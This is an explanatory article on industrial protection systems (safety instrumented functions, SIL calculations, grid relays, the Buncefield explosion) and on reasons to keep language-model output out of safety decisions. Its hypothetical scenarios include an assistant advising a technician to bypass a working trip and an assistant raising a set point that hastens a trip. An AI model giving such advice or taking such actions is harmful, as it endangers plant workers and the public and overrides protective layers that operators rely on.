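# Keeping AI-generated text out of industrial protection systems, and the fallbacks operators need

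## What are protection functions, and how could generated text reach them?

A protection function is fixed logic that brings equipment to a safe state when a measured value crosses a limit, without waiting for anyone's approval. Refineries, chemical plants, power stations and electricity grids all depend on them. For example, one function closes a fuel valve when a furnace loses its flame, and another opens a circuit breaker when a fault drives too much current down a line. Engineers call the protective action a trip. Language-model assistants, which are much newer in these settings, answer operators' questions, draft procedures and control code, and in experiments propose or issue control actions. Whether any of that text can change or prevent a trip depends on how the plant's equipment is connected.

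Take an invented vessel that normally runs at 20 bar. An alarm sounds at 24 bar. At 26 bar a trip closes a shutoff valve in the feed line, and the vessel's design limit is 30 bar. Something blocks the outlet, and the pressure starts to rise by 0.1 bar per second. The alarm comes 40 seconds after the blockage and the trip 60 seconds after it. If nothing closes the feed, the pressure reaches the design limit at 100 seconds. An operator who reacts to the alarm therefore has 20 seconds before the trip acts. (A real vessel of this kind would normally have a mechanical relief valve as well, which these numbers ignore.)

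### From the sensor to the office network

The basic unit of industrial automation is the control loop, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). Operational technology is the computers and devices that act on physical equipment, as opposed to office IT. In a control loop, a sensor takes a measurement, a controller compares it with a target (the set point) and calculates a correction, and an actuator such as a valve, breaker or motor applies the correction. On the invented vessel, a pressure transmitter sends readings to a controller, which opens or closes the outlet valve to hold the pressure at 20 bar. A controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that runs a stored program repeatedly.

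Operators see all this on a screen, the human-machine interface, where they can also change set points. On a single site, a distributed control system usually connects the local controllers. A pipeline or a power grid is too spread out for that, so its owner runs a SCADA system (supervisory control and data acquisition), in which a control centre collects readings from remote stations and sends commands back.

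Engineers commonly sort these layers with the Purdue model, a numbered hierarchy that runs from the physical equipment up to the business.

| Purdue level | What sits there | On the invented vessel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Pressure transmitter, outlet valve |
| 1 | Local controllers | The PLC that holds 20 bar |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line | The operator's screen, with the 24-bar alarm |
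| 3 | Site-wide systems, including the historian (a database of past readings) | Years of pressure records |
| 4 and 5 | Business and corporate networks | Maintenance planning, purchasing, e-mail |

The levels matter for security because firewall rules can be based on them. NIST recommends rules that permit connections only between neighbouring levels, so that an office computer at Level 4 cannot connect directly to a controller at Level 1.

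The levels also help to show where AI is used. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other government agencies, describes the uses at each level. In December 2025, predictive models trained on sensor data typically worked at Levels 0 to 3, where they flagged a failing bearing or an odd reading. Language models typically worked at Levels 4 and 5, perhaps on data exported from the plant. Some of the 2026 experiments put language models at much lower levels.

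### Ordinary control and protection

The basic process control system holds the vessel at 20 bar. When the outlet blocks, the controller responds correctly to the rising pressure by opening the outlet valve wider, but this doesn't help because the blockage is still there. A control loop can also raise the pressure itself if its transmitter sticks at a low reading, because the controller will then close the outlet valve.

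Protection therefore has its own equipment. In a process plant, this is the safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and valves or breakers that carries out automatic safety shutdowns. Each shutdown is a safety instrumented function, which runs from a sensor through the logic to the final element, the valve or breaker that acts. The vessel has one such function, made up of a second pressure transmitter, a small logic unit and the feed shutoff valve. Plants traditionally kept the safety system physically separate from the rest of the control system, with no connection between them. NIST notes that some newer designs let the two communicate or combine them in one vendor's device, though the safety part must still meet the same safety standard.

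A grid divides the work in a similar way. Operators and automatic controls keep voltage and power flows where they should be, and protective relays deal with faults. A protective relay measures current or voltage at the equipment and opens a breaker when it detects a fault. It is programmed locally, so it can act without an instruction from the control centre. It must be able to do so because a short circuit can wreck equipment long before the control centre next collects data from its field stations. NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples of the interval between collections.

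Protection of this kind is deterministic, meaning it gives the same output for the same inputs and internal state, within a known time. The vessel's trip only compares the pressure with 26 bar, so an engineer can test it across its whole range and estimate how often it will fail to act. A failure to act leaves the vessel unprotected. The trip can also act when it isn't needed, which is called a spurious trip. This stops production and puts the plant through a shutdown and restart. Staff can also switch a protection function off on purpose, for instance to test its transmitter. This is called a bypass, and it should be temporary.

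*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026), which presents a test bench for language-model agents in a simulated chemical plant, describes a gap between ordinary control and protection. The control system regulates normal running and the safety system guards against specified hazards, but neither necessarily works out what to do about a fault. Someone, usually an operator reading alarms, has to start the standby pump or cut the feed rate before the process reaches a trip. This is the obvious place to want an assistant. On the invented vessel, the operator has 20 seconds to act after the alarm, or 60 if they notice the pressure as soon as it starts rising.

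### Why a language model's answer can vary

A language model is a program, trained on a large amount of text, that continues a text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains the steps for non-specialists. The model takes in its context, which consists of the question, its instructions, and any documents or readings the surrounding software has added. It computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The software converts the scores to probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the whole calculation.

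The first source of variation is how the software picks each token. Developers usually let it draw at random from the more likely tokens, because the results read better and differ from one another. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks lower-scoring tokens. At temperature zero, it always takes the top-scoring token, so one would expect the same question to get the same answer.

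A language model often gives different outputs for the same request, even at temperature zero. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that, when identical requests were repeated at that setting, gpt-4o-mini gave different outputs about a quarter of the time and llama3.1-8b less than a tenth. Both models are old and small, so their exact rates are probably a poor guide to current ones, but the mechanism is more general. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the sums, so other users' requests can change the answer an operator gets. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab as saying that hosted models vary mainly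 because the load on the server varies.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often batching changes the output of a model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They ran 32,640 next-token decisions alone and then in batches of 32. In a common 16-bit number format, the top token changed in 320 cases, about 1%. In a 32-bit format it never changed, and repeating the runs alone changed nothing either, so batching was the cause. An answer contains many tokens and each one affects those that follow, so even a 1% rate can alter many answers. Before they retrained the model to reduce the problem, 53.8% of its answers to school mathematics problems differed somewhere between the single and the batched run. Many such differences will be only a matter of wording, but a change in a valve number would identify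 a different valve.

The context also varies, because an assistant that reads live plant data seldom gets exactly the same input twice. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the random numbers does not stop a database from changing.

Engineers can remove the batching effect. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a way of serving models repeatably at an average slowdown of about 34%, against 61.5% for an earlier method. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the output is fixed when the model, context, random numbers and arithmetic are fixed. The case for separate protection therefore shouldn't rest on language models being irreducibly random. A model that gives repeatable answers can still be wrong. If asked for the vessel's trip limit, it might return the same incorrect figure of 36 bar every time.

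### Three routes from text to trip

The most direct route is a command issued while the plant is operating. Software parses the model's output into an action, such as a new set point or a pump start, and sends it to the control system. In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) survey work of this kind and recommend using the model as a slow supervisor. It revises targets every few seconds or minutes while a fast conventional controller keeps the process stable. If a call to the model fails, the last target stays in place. In their mathematical analysis, they treat a plausible but wrong output as a disturbance whose size is probably limited. That seems a fair description of a slightly wrong set point, but it fits a command to the wrong valve much less well. They present the resulting stability argument as a design template, not a theorem.

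*OperAItor* takes this run-time route in simulation. Its plant has 22 alarms and 11 independent safety instrumented functions, and 18 of its 20 fault scenarios end in a plant stop if nobody intervenes. The agents propose the kind of actions an operator would take, and may not bypass the protective logic. Their proposals can still affect when a trip happens. Vyas and Mercangöz note that an agent may identify a fault correctly and still recommend something that brings a trip on sooner. Suppose an assistant raises the invented vessel's set point from 20 to 23 bar to increase throughput, without changing anything in the safety system. After a blockage, the alarm now comes at 10 seconds and the trip at 30, which is half the time the trip took before.

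This has also happened on real equipment. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let language-model agents change set points on a working air-handling plant in Korea, of the type used for industrial dry rooms. Every command went through a fixed software layer that checked, among other things, whether the agent had permission to change that point, whether the value was in range and whether a person had recently made a change. The agents brought the controlled variable into its target band in 12 of 14 live runs. The result shows that the route exists in hardware, but it is weak evidence of how safe the route would be on a pressure vessel, because 14 runs are few and an air handler tolerates mistakes better.

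Generated text can also arrive at design time, as control code or as settings that an engineer loads into a controller or relay. The result is an ordinary deterministic program that retains any mistake in the generated text, even though the model may no longer be in use. If the 36-bar answer found its way into the vessel's trip logic, the logic would run as programmed for years, and after a blockage the pressure would pass the design limit without a trip. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) presents an assistant that writes PLC code with four grades of access, from text-only advice up to deployment, which an engineer must explicitly confirm. Even for its demonstration plant, which sorts coloured metal discs, the developers had to explain the physical layout to the model, because the lists of inputs, outputs and labels did not show what the signals meant. The distinction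 between design-time code and run-time commands can also blur. CISA considers systems in which AI actively updates control logic, and advises building in points where a person can intervene.

The last route needs no connection to the plant, because an operator or technician reads generated advice and carries it out on their own authority. For example, suppose the vessel's trip has shut the feed twice in one shift, and a technician asks an assistant on the office network why. The assistant answers that the transmitter is probably drifting and that a bypass will keep production going until someone can replace it, so the technician sets the bypass. If the transmitter was right and the outlet is starting to block, the trip won't shut the feed when the pressure passes 26 bar, and someone will have 40 seconds to notice before it reaches 30 bar.

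A firewall between Levels 4 and 1 does not block this advice route, because a person reads the text and carries the advice across. CISA lists fabricated but plausible answers among the risks of AI in operational technology, with possible results including unsafe operating conditions and equipment damage, and its introduction raises the concern that people may bypass safety processes. The guidance is voluntary and gives no count of incidents, so it does not show how often this happens. Still, of the three routes, this one depends least on the technology. Even if a plant keeps models disconnected from its controllers and forbids generated code, its staff may still consult an assistant.

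## How does deterministic protection work in plants and grids?

The technician's bypass disabled a chain of equipment consisting of a transmitter, a logic unit and a valve. That chain protects the vessel only if all of it acts in time and no part has already failed unnoticed.

### From the transmitters to the valve

On the invented vessel, the pressure takes 40 seconds to rise from the trip point at 26 bar to the design limit at 30 bar, and the shutdown must finish in that time. The transmitter turns the pressure into an electrical signal, which the logic unit reads and compares with 26 bar several times a second. When the reading reaches 26 bar, the logic unit cuts the power to a small solenoid valve that holds compressed air in the feed valve's actuator. Without power, the solenoid valve releases the air, and a spring pushes the feed valve shut. A power cut or a burst air line would also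 shut the feed, which would be a spurious trip but would leave the vessel safe.

Suppose the transmitter and logic together take 1 second and the valve takes 10 seconds to close. Even if the pressure kept rising at its full rate until the valve had closed completely, it would peak at 27.1 bar. On the same pessimistic assumption, a valve that has stiffened and takes 50 seconds would let the pressure reach 31.1 bar. A test that only checks whether the valve closes would pass it, so the test also has to time the closure.

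The 20 seconds between alarm and trip give the operator a chance to find the right action and avoid a shutdown, while the shutdown's own 40 seconds serve a different purpose. If the operator spends the 20 seconds on a wrong idea, whether their own or an assistant's, the plant loses some production, provided that the trip works and the wrong idea did not involve disabling it.

If a plant relies on a single transmitter and it sticks at 20 bar, the logic never receives the reading of 26 that would trip the feed. With a second transmitter, either one could be allowed to trip the feed, but then a false high reading from either would stop the plant. Requiring both to agree prevents most spurious trips, but one stuck transmitter then blocks the trip again. Two-out-of-three voting deals with both problems. The logic trips when at least two of three transmitters read 26 bar or more, so the middle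 reading decides. If one sticks at 20 while the others read 26.0 and 26.1, the feed valve closes. If one jumps to 40 while the others read 20, the valve stays open, and the logic can raise an alarm so that someone repairs the faulty device. *Verification of the IEC 61508 PFH formula for 2oo3 configuration* (2020) describes this architecture as commonly used in the process industry.

### How often a trip fails

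The failures that matter most for protection stay hidden until a test or a real emergency. Engineers call them dangerous undetected failures. A transmitter stuck at its normal reading is one example, at least when there is no second transmitter to compare it with.

Suppose a single transmitter fails in this way once per million hours of service, or about once in 114 years, and a technician tests it every year (8,760 hours). The chance of a failure in any one year is about 0.0088. On average the failure comes halfway between two tests and lasts until the second one, so the transmitter is out of action for half the interval. This gives the usual approximation for a single channel:

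probability of failure on demand ≈ dangerous undetected failure rate × test interval / 2

With these numbers the result is 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0044, or one failure in about 230 demands. *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, restricts this approximation to functions that face no more than one demand a year and assumes that repairs take little time compared with the test interval.

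The safety integrity levels sort these probabilities into bands, each ten times stricter than the one before. The bands below come from *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop by the 61508 Association, an industry group that promotes the functional-safety standard IEC 61508.

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
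| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

The single transmitter's figure of 0.0044 falls in the SIL 2 band. If the plant tests it every three years instead of every year, the figure rises to 0.013 and the unchanged transmitter drops to SIL 1.

Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Chapter 8. Calculation of PFD using RBD* that the same number is also the average fraction of time the function is out of action, which makes it useful for judging a bypass. For the transmitter, that is 38 hours a year, averaged over many years, in most of which nothing fails. If staff bypass the trip for one 48-hour weekend while the vessel keeps running, they more than double the expected time without protection that year. Lundteigen and Rausand give a similar example for repairs, in which two redundant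 devices have a probability of hidden failure of only 0.000026. Taking both out of service for a month whenever one needs repair, with the plant still running, adds about 0.0015, or 57 times as much.

A safety integrity level applies to the whole function, however, not just the transmitter. A failure in the sensors, the logic or the final element can prevent the trip, so their failure probabilities add up. The 61508 Association uses a dangerous undetected failure rate of 2.1 per million hours for a shutoff valve with its actuator and solenoid. One such valve, tested yearly, contributes about 0.0092 to the total. The transmitter brings the total to 0.0136, so the vessel's function is SIL 1 even without counting the logic.

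Three transmitters with two-out-of-three voting make the sensor part much more reliable, because it fails only if two of them have failed at the same time. If the transmitters failed independently, the probability of failure would be (failure rate × test interval)², or 0.000077, which is 57 times lower than with one transmitter.

Real transmitters share things, though. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Chapter 10. Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, distinguish a single shock that disables several devices at once from a shared stress, such as heat, humidity or vibration, that wears them out over a period. A technician who calibrates all three transmitters with the same faulty instrument would also do it. The usual model assumes that a fixed fraction of each device's failures, called beta, affects all of them together. With a beta of 5%, the calculation has two parts:

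(0.95 × 0.00876)² + 0.05 × 0.00876 / 2 ≈ 0.00007 + 0.00022 ≈ 0.0003

The first part comes from independent failures and the second from shared ones. Shared causes make up about three quarters of the total, although they are only a twentieth of each transmitter's failures. With shared causes included, three transmitters are about 15 times better than one, compared with 57 times if all failures were independent. In this model, a fourth or fifth transmitter of the same kind could not bring the total below 0.00022. To get lower, the owner would have to test more often or reduce what the transmitters have in common, for instance by buying them from different makers or connecting them to the vessel through separate pipes.

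The 61508 Association works through a complete function of this type, with three pressure transmitters, duplicated logic and two shutoff valves, either of which can stop the flow. With yearly tests, the transmitters contribute 0.00024 to the probability that the function fails when needed, the logic 0.0000019 and the valves 0.00105. The total is 0.00129, so the function reduces the risk by a factor of 777. The valves account for about four fifths of the total and the logic for roughly one part in 700, so a more sophisticated logic unit could hardly lower it.

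That answer is also somewhat optimistic. The standard requires a larger beta for two-out-of-three groups than for pairs, and applying it lowers the risk reduction from 777 to 717. A much bigger correction is needed because the first calculation assumes that a yearly test finds every hidden fault. The usual valve test consists of closing the valve, timing it and looking it over, which doesn't show whether the closed valve leaks. Internal leakage makes up 15% of the valve failures in the Association's breakdown. When the calculation allows for imperfect tests, the risk reduction falls to 295. All three results are in the SIL 2 band, which spans a factor of ten, so the SIL rating alone wouldn't show the difference.

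### Why layers must be independent

A plant rarely depends on one safeguard. On the vessel, ordinary control comes first, then the alarm and the operator, then the trip. Engineers call these layers of protection, and they are useful because their failure probabilities multiply. Suppose the outlet blocks once every five years, the operator fails to deal with the alarm one time in ten (an optimistic figure, given how little time the operator has), and the trip fails with probability 0.0044, counting only its transmitter. Pressure then exceeds the design limit 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.0044 = 0.000088 times a year, or about once in 11,000 years.

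The multiplication is valid only if a failure of one layer doesn't make a failure of the next more likely. Suppose a designer feeds the alarm and the trip from the same transmitter to save money. If the transmitter sticks, no alarm prompts the operator to respond, so the one-in-ten factor no longer applies. The result becomes 0.2 × 0.0044, or once in about 1,100 years, even though the plant still appears to have the same number of layers.

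Ordinary control and protection can also fail from the same cause. If a stuck transmitter makes the controller drive the pressure up, an alarm that uses the same transmitter stays silent. For this reason, Lundteigen and Rausand allow the probability of failure on demand to be used only when the protection is independent of the control system. Their example is a storage tank whose overfill protection has its own level transmitter, logic and valve. The same reasoning applies to networks, since the two layers share any computer that can write to both the controller and the trip logic.

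### How relays protect a grid

The usual emergency on a grid is a short circuit, caused for example by lightning or a branch touching a line. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, divides relay reliability into two parts in *Reliability Fundamentals of System Protection* (2010). Dependability is the certainty that a relay will operate when it should, and security is the certainty that it won't operate when it shouldn't. A lapse in dependability corresponds to a failure on demand in a process plant, and a lapse in security corresponds to a spurious trip.

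The simplest kind of relay, the overcurrent relay, responds only to the size of the current. A large fault does damage faster than a small one, so many of these relays use a curve that gives a shorter delay at higher current. Schneider Electric's *Appendix D IEC255 Inverse Time Tables* gives the IEC standard inverse curve as 0.14 / (I^0.02 − 1) seconds, where I is the current divided by the relay's pickup setting. An engineer scales the curve with a time multiplier. IEC (2009), the international electrical standards body, puts the constants for such curves in a binding annex of its relay standard, so relays from different makers can follow the same curve.

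Suppose a relay has a pickup of 400 amperes and a time multiplier of 0.1, and a fault on its line draws 4,000 amperes. The current is ten times pickup, and 10^0.02 is 1.0471, so the delay is 0.1 × 0.14 / (1.0471 − 1), or about 0.3 seconds. At 800 amperes, twice pickup, the relay trips after about 1 second. Below 400 amperes it doesn't trip at all. An engineer can check each result with a pocket calculator before the relay goes into service.

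The multiplier also makes relays act in the right order. If the next relay towards the power station has the same pickup and a multiplier of 0.2, it waits about 0.6 seconds for the same fault. Normally the breaker nearer the fault opens first and the second relay resets. If that breaker fails to open, the second relay opens its own breaker and more customers lose power. NERC calls this ordering selectivity, and it is meant to disconnect as little equipment as possible.

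Current alone is generally not selective enough to protect long transmission lines. A distance relay divides the voltage at its end of the line by the current to get an impedance, and a line's impedance grows with its length. On a hypothetical 100-kilometre line with an impedance of 0.4 ohms per kilometre, a fault that lowers the voltage to 60,000 volts and draws 3,000 amperes gives 20 ohms, so the fault is about 50 kilometres away. In normal operation, the same line might carry 500 amperes at 133,000 volts, which gives 266 ohms, far outside the relay's reach.

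McDermott, Doty and colleagues (2020), in *Cybersecurity for Distance Relay Protection*, describe how engineers turn this into a stepped scheme. For faults in the first 80% of the line, the relay trips without deliberate delay, and the breaker can clear the fault in about 5 cycles of the alternating current, or 0.08 seconds at 60 hertz. Near the far end, the relay can't reliably distinguish a fault on its own line from one just beyond it, so it waits long enough for a relay on the next line to act first if the fault is there. Clearing then takes about 25 cycles (0.4 seconds). A third zone, which backs up the next line, takes 60 to 90 cycles. The scheme needs no communication between the two ends of the line, but its slower response near the far end may let a temporary fault become permanent, damage a transformer or destabilize the generators.

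A differential relay avoids this problem by comparing the current at both ends. The differential current is the sum of all currents entering and leaving a section, measured with consistent polarity (IEEE, 2010). If 800 amperes enter a healthy line and 800 leave it, the two currents have opposite signs and sum to nearly zero. When a fault inside the line draws current from both ends, the sum is large and both breakers open at once.

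A line differential relay needs a communication channel to compare the currents at the two ends of the line, and the known time that makes protection deterministic is measured here in milliseconds. McDermott and colleagues calculate that a delay error of one millisecond creates an apparent difference of 37% of the line current when the true difference is zero. On the healthy 800-ampere line, about 300 amperes would appear to be missing. A relay can correct for a delay it has measured, but an unexpected change in the delay could look like a fault.

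The fourth kind of protection deals with a shortage of generation. When a large power station fails, the remaining generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls. If it falls far enough, more generators disconnect to protect themselves, and the shortage gets worse. Under-frequency relays stop this by disconnecting blocks of customers at preset frequencies, which is called load shedding. Like fault relays, they act on local measurements. PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States, includes a section on load shedding in its *Protective Relaying Philosophy and Design Guidelines*.

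Grid frequency can fall too quickly for operators to discuss a response. Suppose a hypothetical 60-hertz grid suddenly lacks a tenth of the power it needs, and its rotating machines store enough energy to supply its full load for 4 seconds. The frequency starts to fall at 60 × 0.1 / (2 × 4) = 0.75 hertz per second and passes a first load-shedding threshold of 59.3 hertz in a little under a second. Operators deal with the aftermath, so PJM's *Relays* (2025), a course for operators, includes the actions to take after a relay has operated in its objectives.

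Relays, too, can fail from a shared cause. NERC counts the station's battery supply and the breaker's trip coil as parts of the protection system, along with the relay and its sensors. A loss of power closes the valve on the vessel, but a typical breaker needs power to trip, so a dead battery can disable every relay in a substation. Important lines therefore have backup protection. McDermott and colleagues advise against using the same product for the main and backup relays, since one flaw in its hardware or firmware could disable both.

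### Buncefield, and what fixed logic cannot do

A deterministic function does exactly what its equipment and settings make it do, and either can be wrong. *A Systematic Approach to Meet NERC PRC-027-1 Requirements* (Patel, Paraiso and colleagues, 2022), citing NERC, calls wrong settings a leading factor in undesired relay operations. Failed equipment is harder to notice because, as NERC points out, a relay may wait years for a fault, and until then a broken relay looks the same as a working one unless someone monitors or tests it.

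The explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005 shows how such failures combine. The fullest account of the causes is *Buncefield*, the official investigation by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates Britain's major-hazard sites. On the evening of 10 December, a pipeline began to deliver petrol into Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres. The tank had a gauge that showed its level in the control room, with alarms set at three heights. Above them was an independent high-level switch, meant to sound a final alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines.

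At 03:05 the next morning the gauge stuck. The displayed level stayed flat while the tank went on filling, and the three alarms could not sound because they all depended on that gauge. The supervisors normally relied on the alarms, and the display for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of windows on the only screen. The high-level switch did not act either. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from vents in the roof. It formed a vapour cloud about 360 metres across, which exploded just after 06:01, probably when the fire-water pump started. More than 40 people were injured but nobody died, perhaps because it was early on a Sunday. The fire burned for five days.

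The people on the invented vessel have seconds to react. The staff at Buncefield had two and a half hours between the gauge sticking and the overflow, but they couldn't use that time because they had no sign that anything was wrong.

The switch failed because of its test lever. A technician tested the switch by raising the lever to simulate a full tank, then returning it to the horizontal. The lever could also go below the horizontal, a position intended for tanks where the switch guarded against low levels, but on Tank 912 that position disabled the switch. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal, but the installers apparently took it for an anti-tamper device and left it off. After periodic tests, the lever was either left in the disabled position or free to fall into it. The formula for the probability of failure on demand assumes that each test restores the equipment to working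 order, but on this tank a scheduled test could disable the switch and would still have been recorded as a success.

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its top position and letting it settle, and not every episode was logged. The COMAH Competent Authority observes that the gauge was unreliable and the switch frequently inoperable, so each increased the dependence on the other. Multiplying the two failure probabilities from a data sheet would have produced a reassuringly low figure that did not apply to this tank.

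The screen also showed a red emergency stop button for the tank valves, which several supervisors believed would work, but nobody had ever connected it. Accounts differ on whether software could have caught the stuck gauge. The COMAH Competent Authority writes that later versions of the gauging system could compare the level with the filling data and raise an alarm. A paper hosted by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre describes a discrepancy alarm that was already installed but apparently not set up correctly for Tank 912 that night.

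Courts convicted five companies, which had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*. The official investigation repeats a lesson from an earlier refinery explosion in Texas: protection should not depend on an operator's response to alarms, and overfill protection should be independent of normal monitoring. Buncefield strongly supports that lesson, but it also suggests that a separate device is not enough. The switch was separate from the gauge, and it still failed because nobody on the site understood its lever.

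The last limit is that fixed logic covers only the hazards someone thought of, and better maintenance would not change that. If an outside fire weakens the vessel's steel until it can no longer hold 25 bar, the trip does nothing, even though it is working as designed. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* (2007) begin with a systematic assessment of the safety integrity levels that a site needs. Such an assessment starts from a list of hazards, but the Buncefield explosion was far more powerful than anyone could reasonably have expected from what was known at the time.

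## What are the reasons for keeping language models out of the safety decision?

The trip on the invented vessel ignores fires outside the vessel because nobody wrote a rule for them. A language model given the fire alarm and the maintenance log along with the pressure might detect the danger and shut the feed. This makes a reasonable case for giving a model some part in the safety decision, which is the decision to trip, to hold off a trip, or to allow an action that a protection rule might forbid. Engineers and government agencies give several reasons against doing so, some stronger than others.

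### The model may lack the information

Nobody can tell from the words of a command alone whether to allow it. Suppose an operator types "set machine speed to 100 RPM" into a chat window that can change a machine's settings. The machine has a light curtain, a set of light beams that detects a person reaching into the danger zone. The interlock permits the new speed if the beams are clear, but the machine must stay at zero if something interrupts them.

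*The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) turns this example into a proof. A checker that sees only the text, and always gives the same answer to the same text, must be wrong in one of the two states. Random answers don't help. If the checker answers "allow" with probability q, it is right about the clear curtain with probability q and right about the interrupted one with probability 1 − q, so the expected number of correct answers is q + (1 − q) = 1 out of 2, whatever q is. The proof doesn't depend on how the checker works, so it holds for a model of any size and for a human expert who can't see the machine.

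They propose an "answerability audit", in which evaluators check whether a model received the information it needed before they blame its reasoning. To demonstrate it, they wrote 15 pairs of test cases. Each pair combines one command with two machine states that require opposite answers, and the pair counts as correct only if the model gets both right. They gave four small open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) the command alone, then added the safety rules, and finally added the machine state. They asked each question five times and scored the most frequent answer.

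| Model | Correct pairs of 15, command only | With rules | With rules and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 0 | 13 |

The three correct pairs without machine state were luck, since the two prompts in each pair were identical and the answers varied between repeats. An ordinary accuracy score would have hidden the problem. Given only the command, Mistral 7B always allowed it and Mistral Small always denied it. Because 33 of the 50 test cases called for denial, Mistral Small scored 66% and Mistral 7B 34%, although neither could tell apart the two cases in any pair.

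The scores are weak evidence about language models in general. The researchers built the test themselves, and only one of the three systems used rules from a real controller. They didn't test larger models, and the machine states they supplied were clean, complete and current. A leading model might well get all 15 pairs right if it had the machine state, but without that state the proof applies to it too.

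This reason rules out filters that read only text. Llama-Guard 3, a model that screens text for harmful content, flagged none of the 28 commands that tested an interlock. The reason does not rule out a model with live plant data, but once software has the rules and the machine state, a short program can apply the rules directly. Taukoor and colleagues wrote one that got all 15 pairs right, which was guaranteed because the same rules defined the right answers. Where a written rule exists, using a model instead adds a chance of error and has no benefit. A model could be more useful for cases without a rule, such as the fire.

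The plant state used for a decision must also still be accurate when the action takes effect. On the invented vessel, if a model takes 20 seconds to answer after a blockage, the pressure reading it used is 2 bar too low by the time it answers. Some designs omit the final check. Taukoor and colleagues cite a system by Hofmann and colleagues in which a language model changes values on a spray-coating machine with no safety check between the model and the controller, though its designers note that one could be added.

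### Nobody has shown how often it fails

Suppose an engineer gives a model n test demands and it handles all of them correctly. If its true probability of failure is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The engineer looks for the value of p at which a clean run would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. If p were above 3/n, the test would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so the engineer can claim with 95% confidence that p is below 3/n. The engineer needs 300 clean demands to show a failure probability below 0.01, the limit for SIL 2, and 3,000 to show one below 0.001, the limit for SIL 3. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give the same figures for 95% confidence, and 460 and 4,600 for 99%. A single failure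 among the 300 would raise the 95% bound from 0.01 to about 0.016.

Real emergencies are too rare to provide this many demands. If the vessel's outlet blocks once every five years, 300 demands take 1,500 years. In a simulator, at one minute each, 3,000 demands take 50 hours. The number of demands alone therefore doesn't rule out a language model, but the conditions attached to that number are much harder to meet.

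One condition is that the test demands must follow the same distribution as future demands. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distributions be "identical" and give an example to show why similar ones aren't enough. Some critical software has a maintenance mode that is switched on by a particular combination of inputs, and the critical function routinely fails in that mode. The supplier's operating records don't contain that combination. A new customer whose plant occasionally produces it will see failures that the records gave no reason to expect.

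The wording and layout of a request are also part of a language model's input. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment in which changing the format of prompts, but not their meaning, shifted LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That model is old, and newer ones are probably less sensitive to format. Still, a test has to include the formats that the plant's software and staff will produce, in realistic proportions.

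The demands must also be independent. An engineer who simulates the same blockage 300 times with slightly different sensor noise has mostly tested one demand. Zhao warns that 2,000 related responses can hold far less information than 2,000 independent ones. Ladkin (2015) writes in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* that some nuclear protection systems suit the method because they return to a fixed starting state after each demand. An assistant that keeps its conversation history doesn't return to a fixed state unless its owner clears the history each time.

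Finally, the tester must notice every failure. A tester can easily see that a valve stayed open, but may mistake a plausible wrong diagnosis for a correct one. Zhao describes a study in which people missed some of the models' errors, particularly on difficult questions.

*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) shows how narrow a sound claim of this type can be. The study used language models to translate ordinary language into SysML v2, a formal notation for describing engineered systems. On the first attempt, 309 of 604 outputs conformed to the notation. When a conformance check guided further attempts, all 604 did, which puts the failure rate below about 0.5% with 95% confidence. That figure applies only to the models combined with the check, on requests drawn from the same mixture. It also covers only conformance to the notation, so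 a description that passes the check may still describe the plant incorrectly.

The evidence also applies only to the configuration that the engineer tested. According to Zhao, this includes the model's weights, its standing instructions (the system prompt), the settings for picking tokens, the document search, the filters, the cache and the routing of requests. If the vendor replaces the model after four months, the 3,000 clean demands came from a system that the plant no longer uses, and a cautious assessor would restart the count at zero. After a small change to ordinary software, an engineer can sometimes show which functions are unaffected and keep the evidence for those. This is hard to show for a language model, because even a short addition to the prompt becomes part of the input to every answer.

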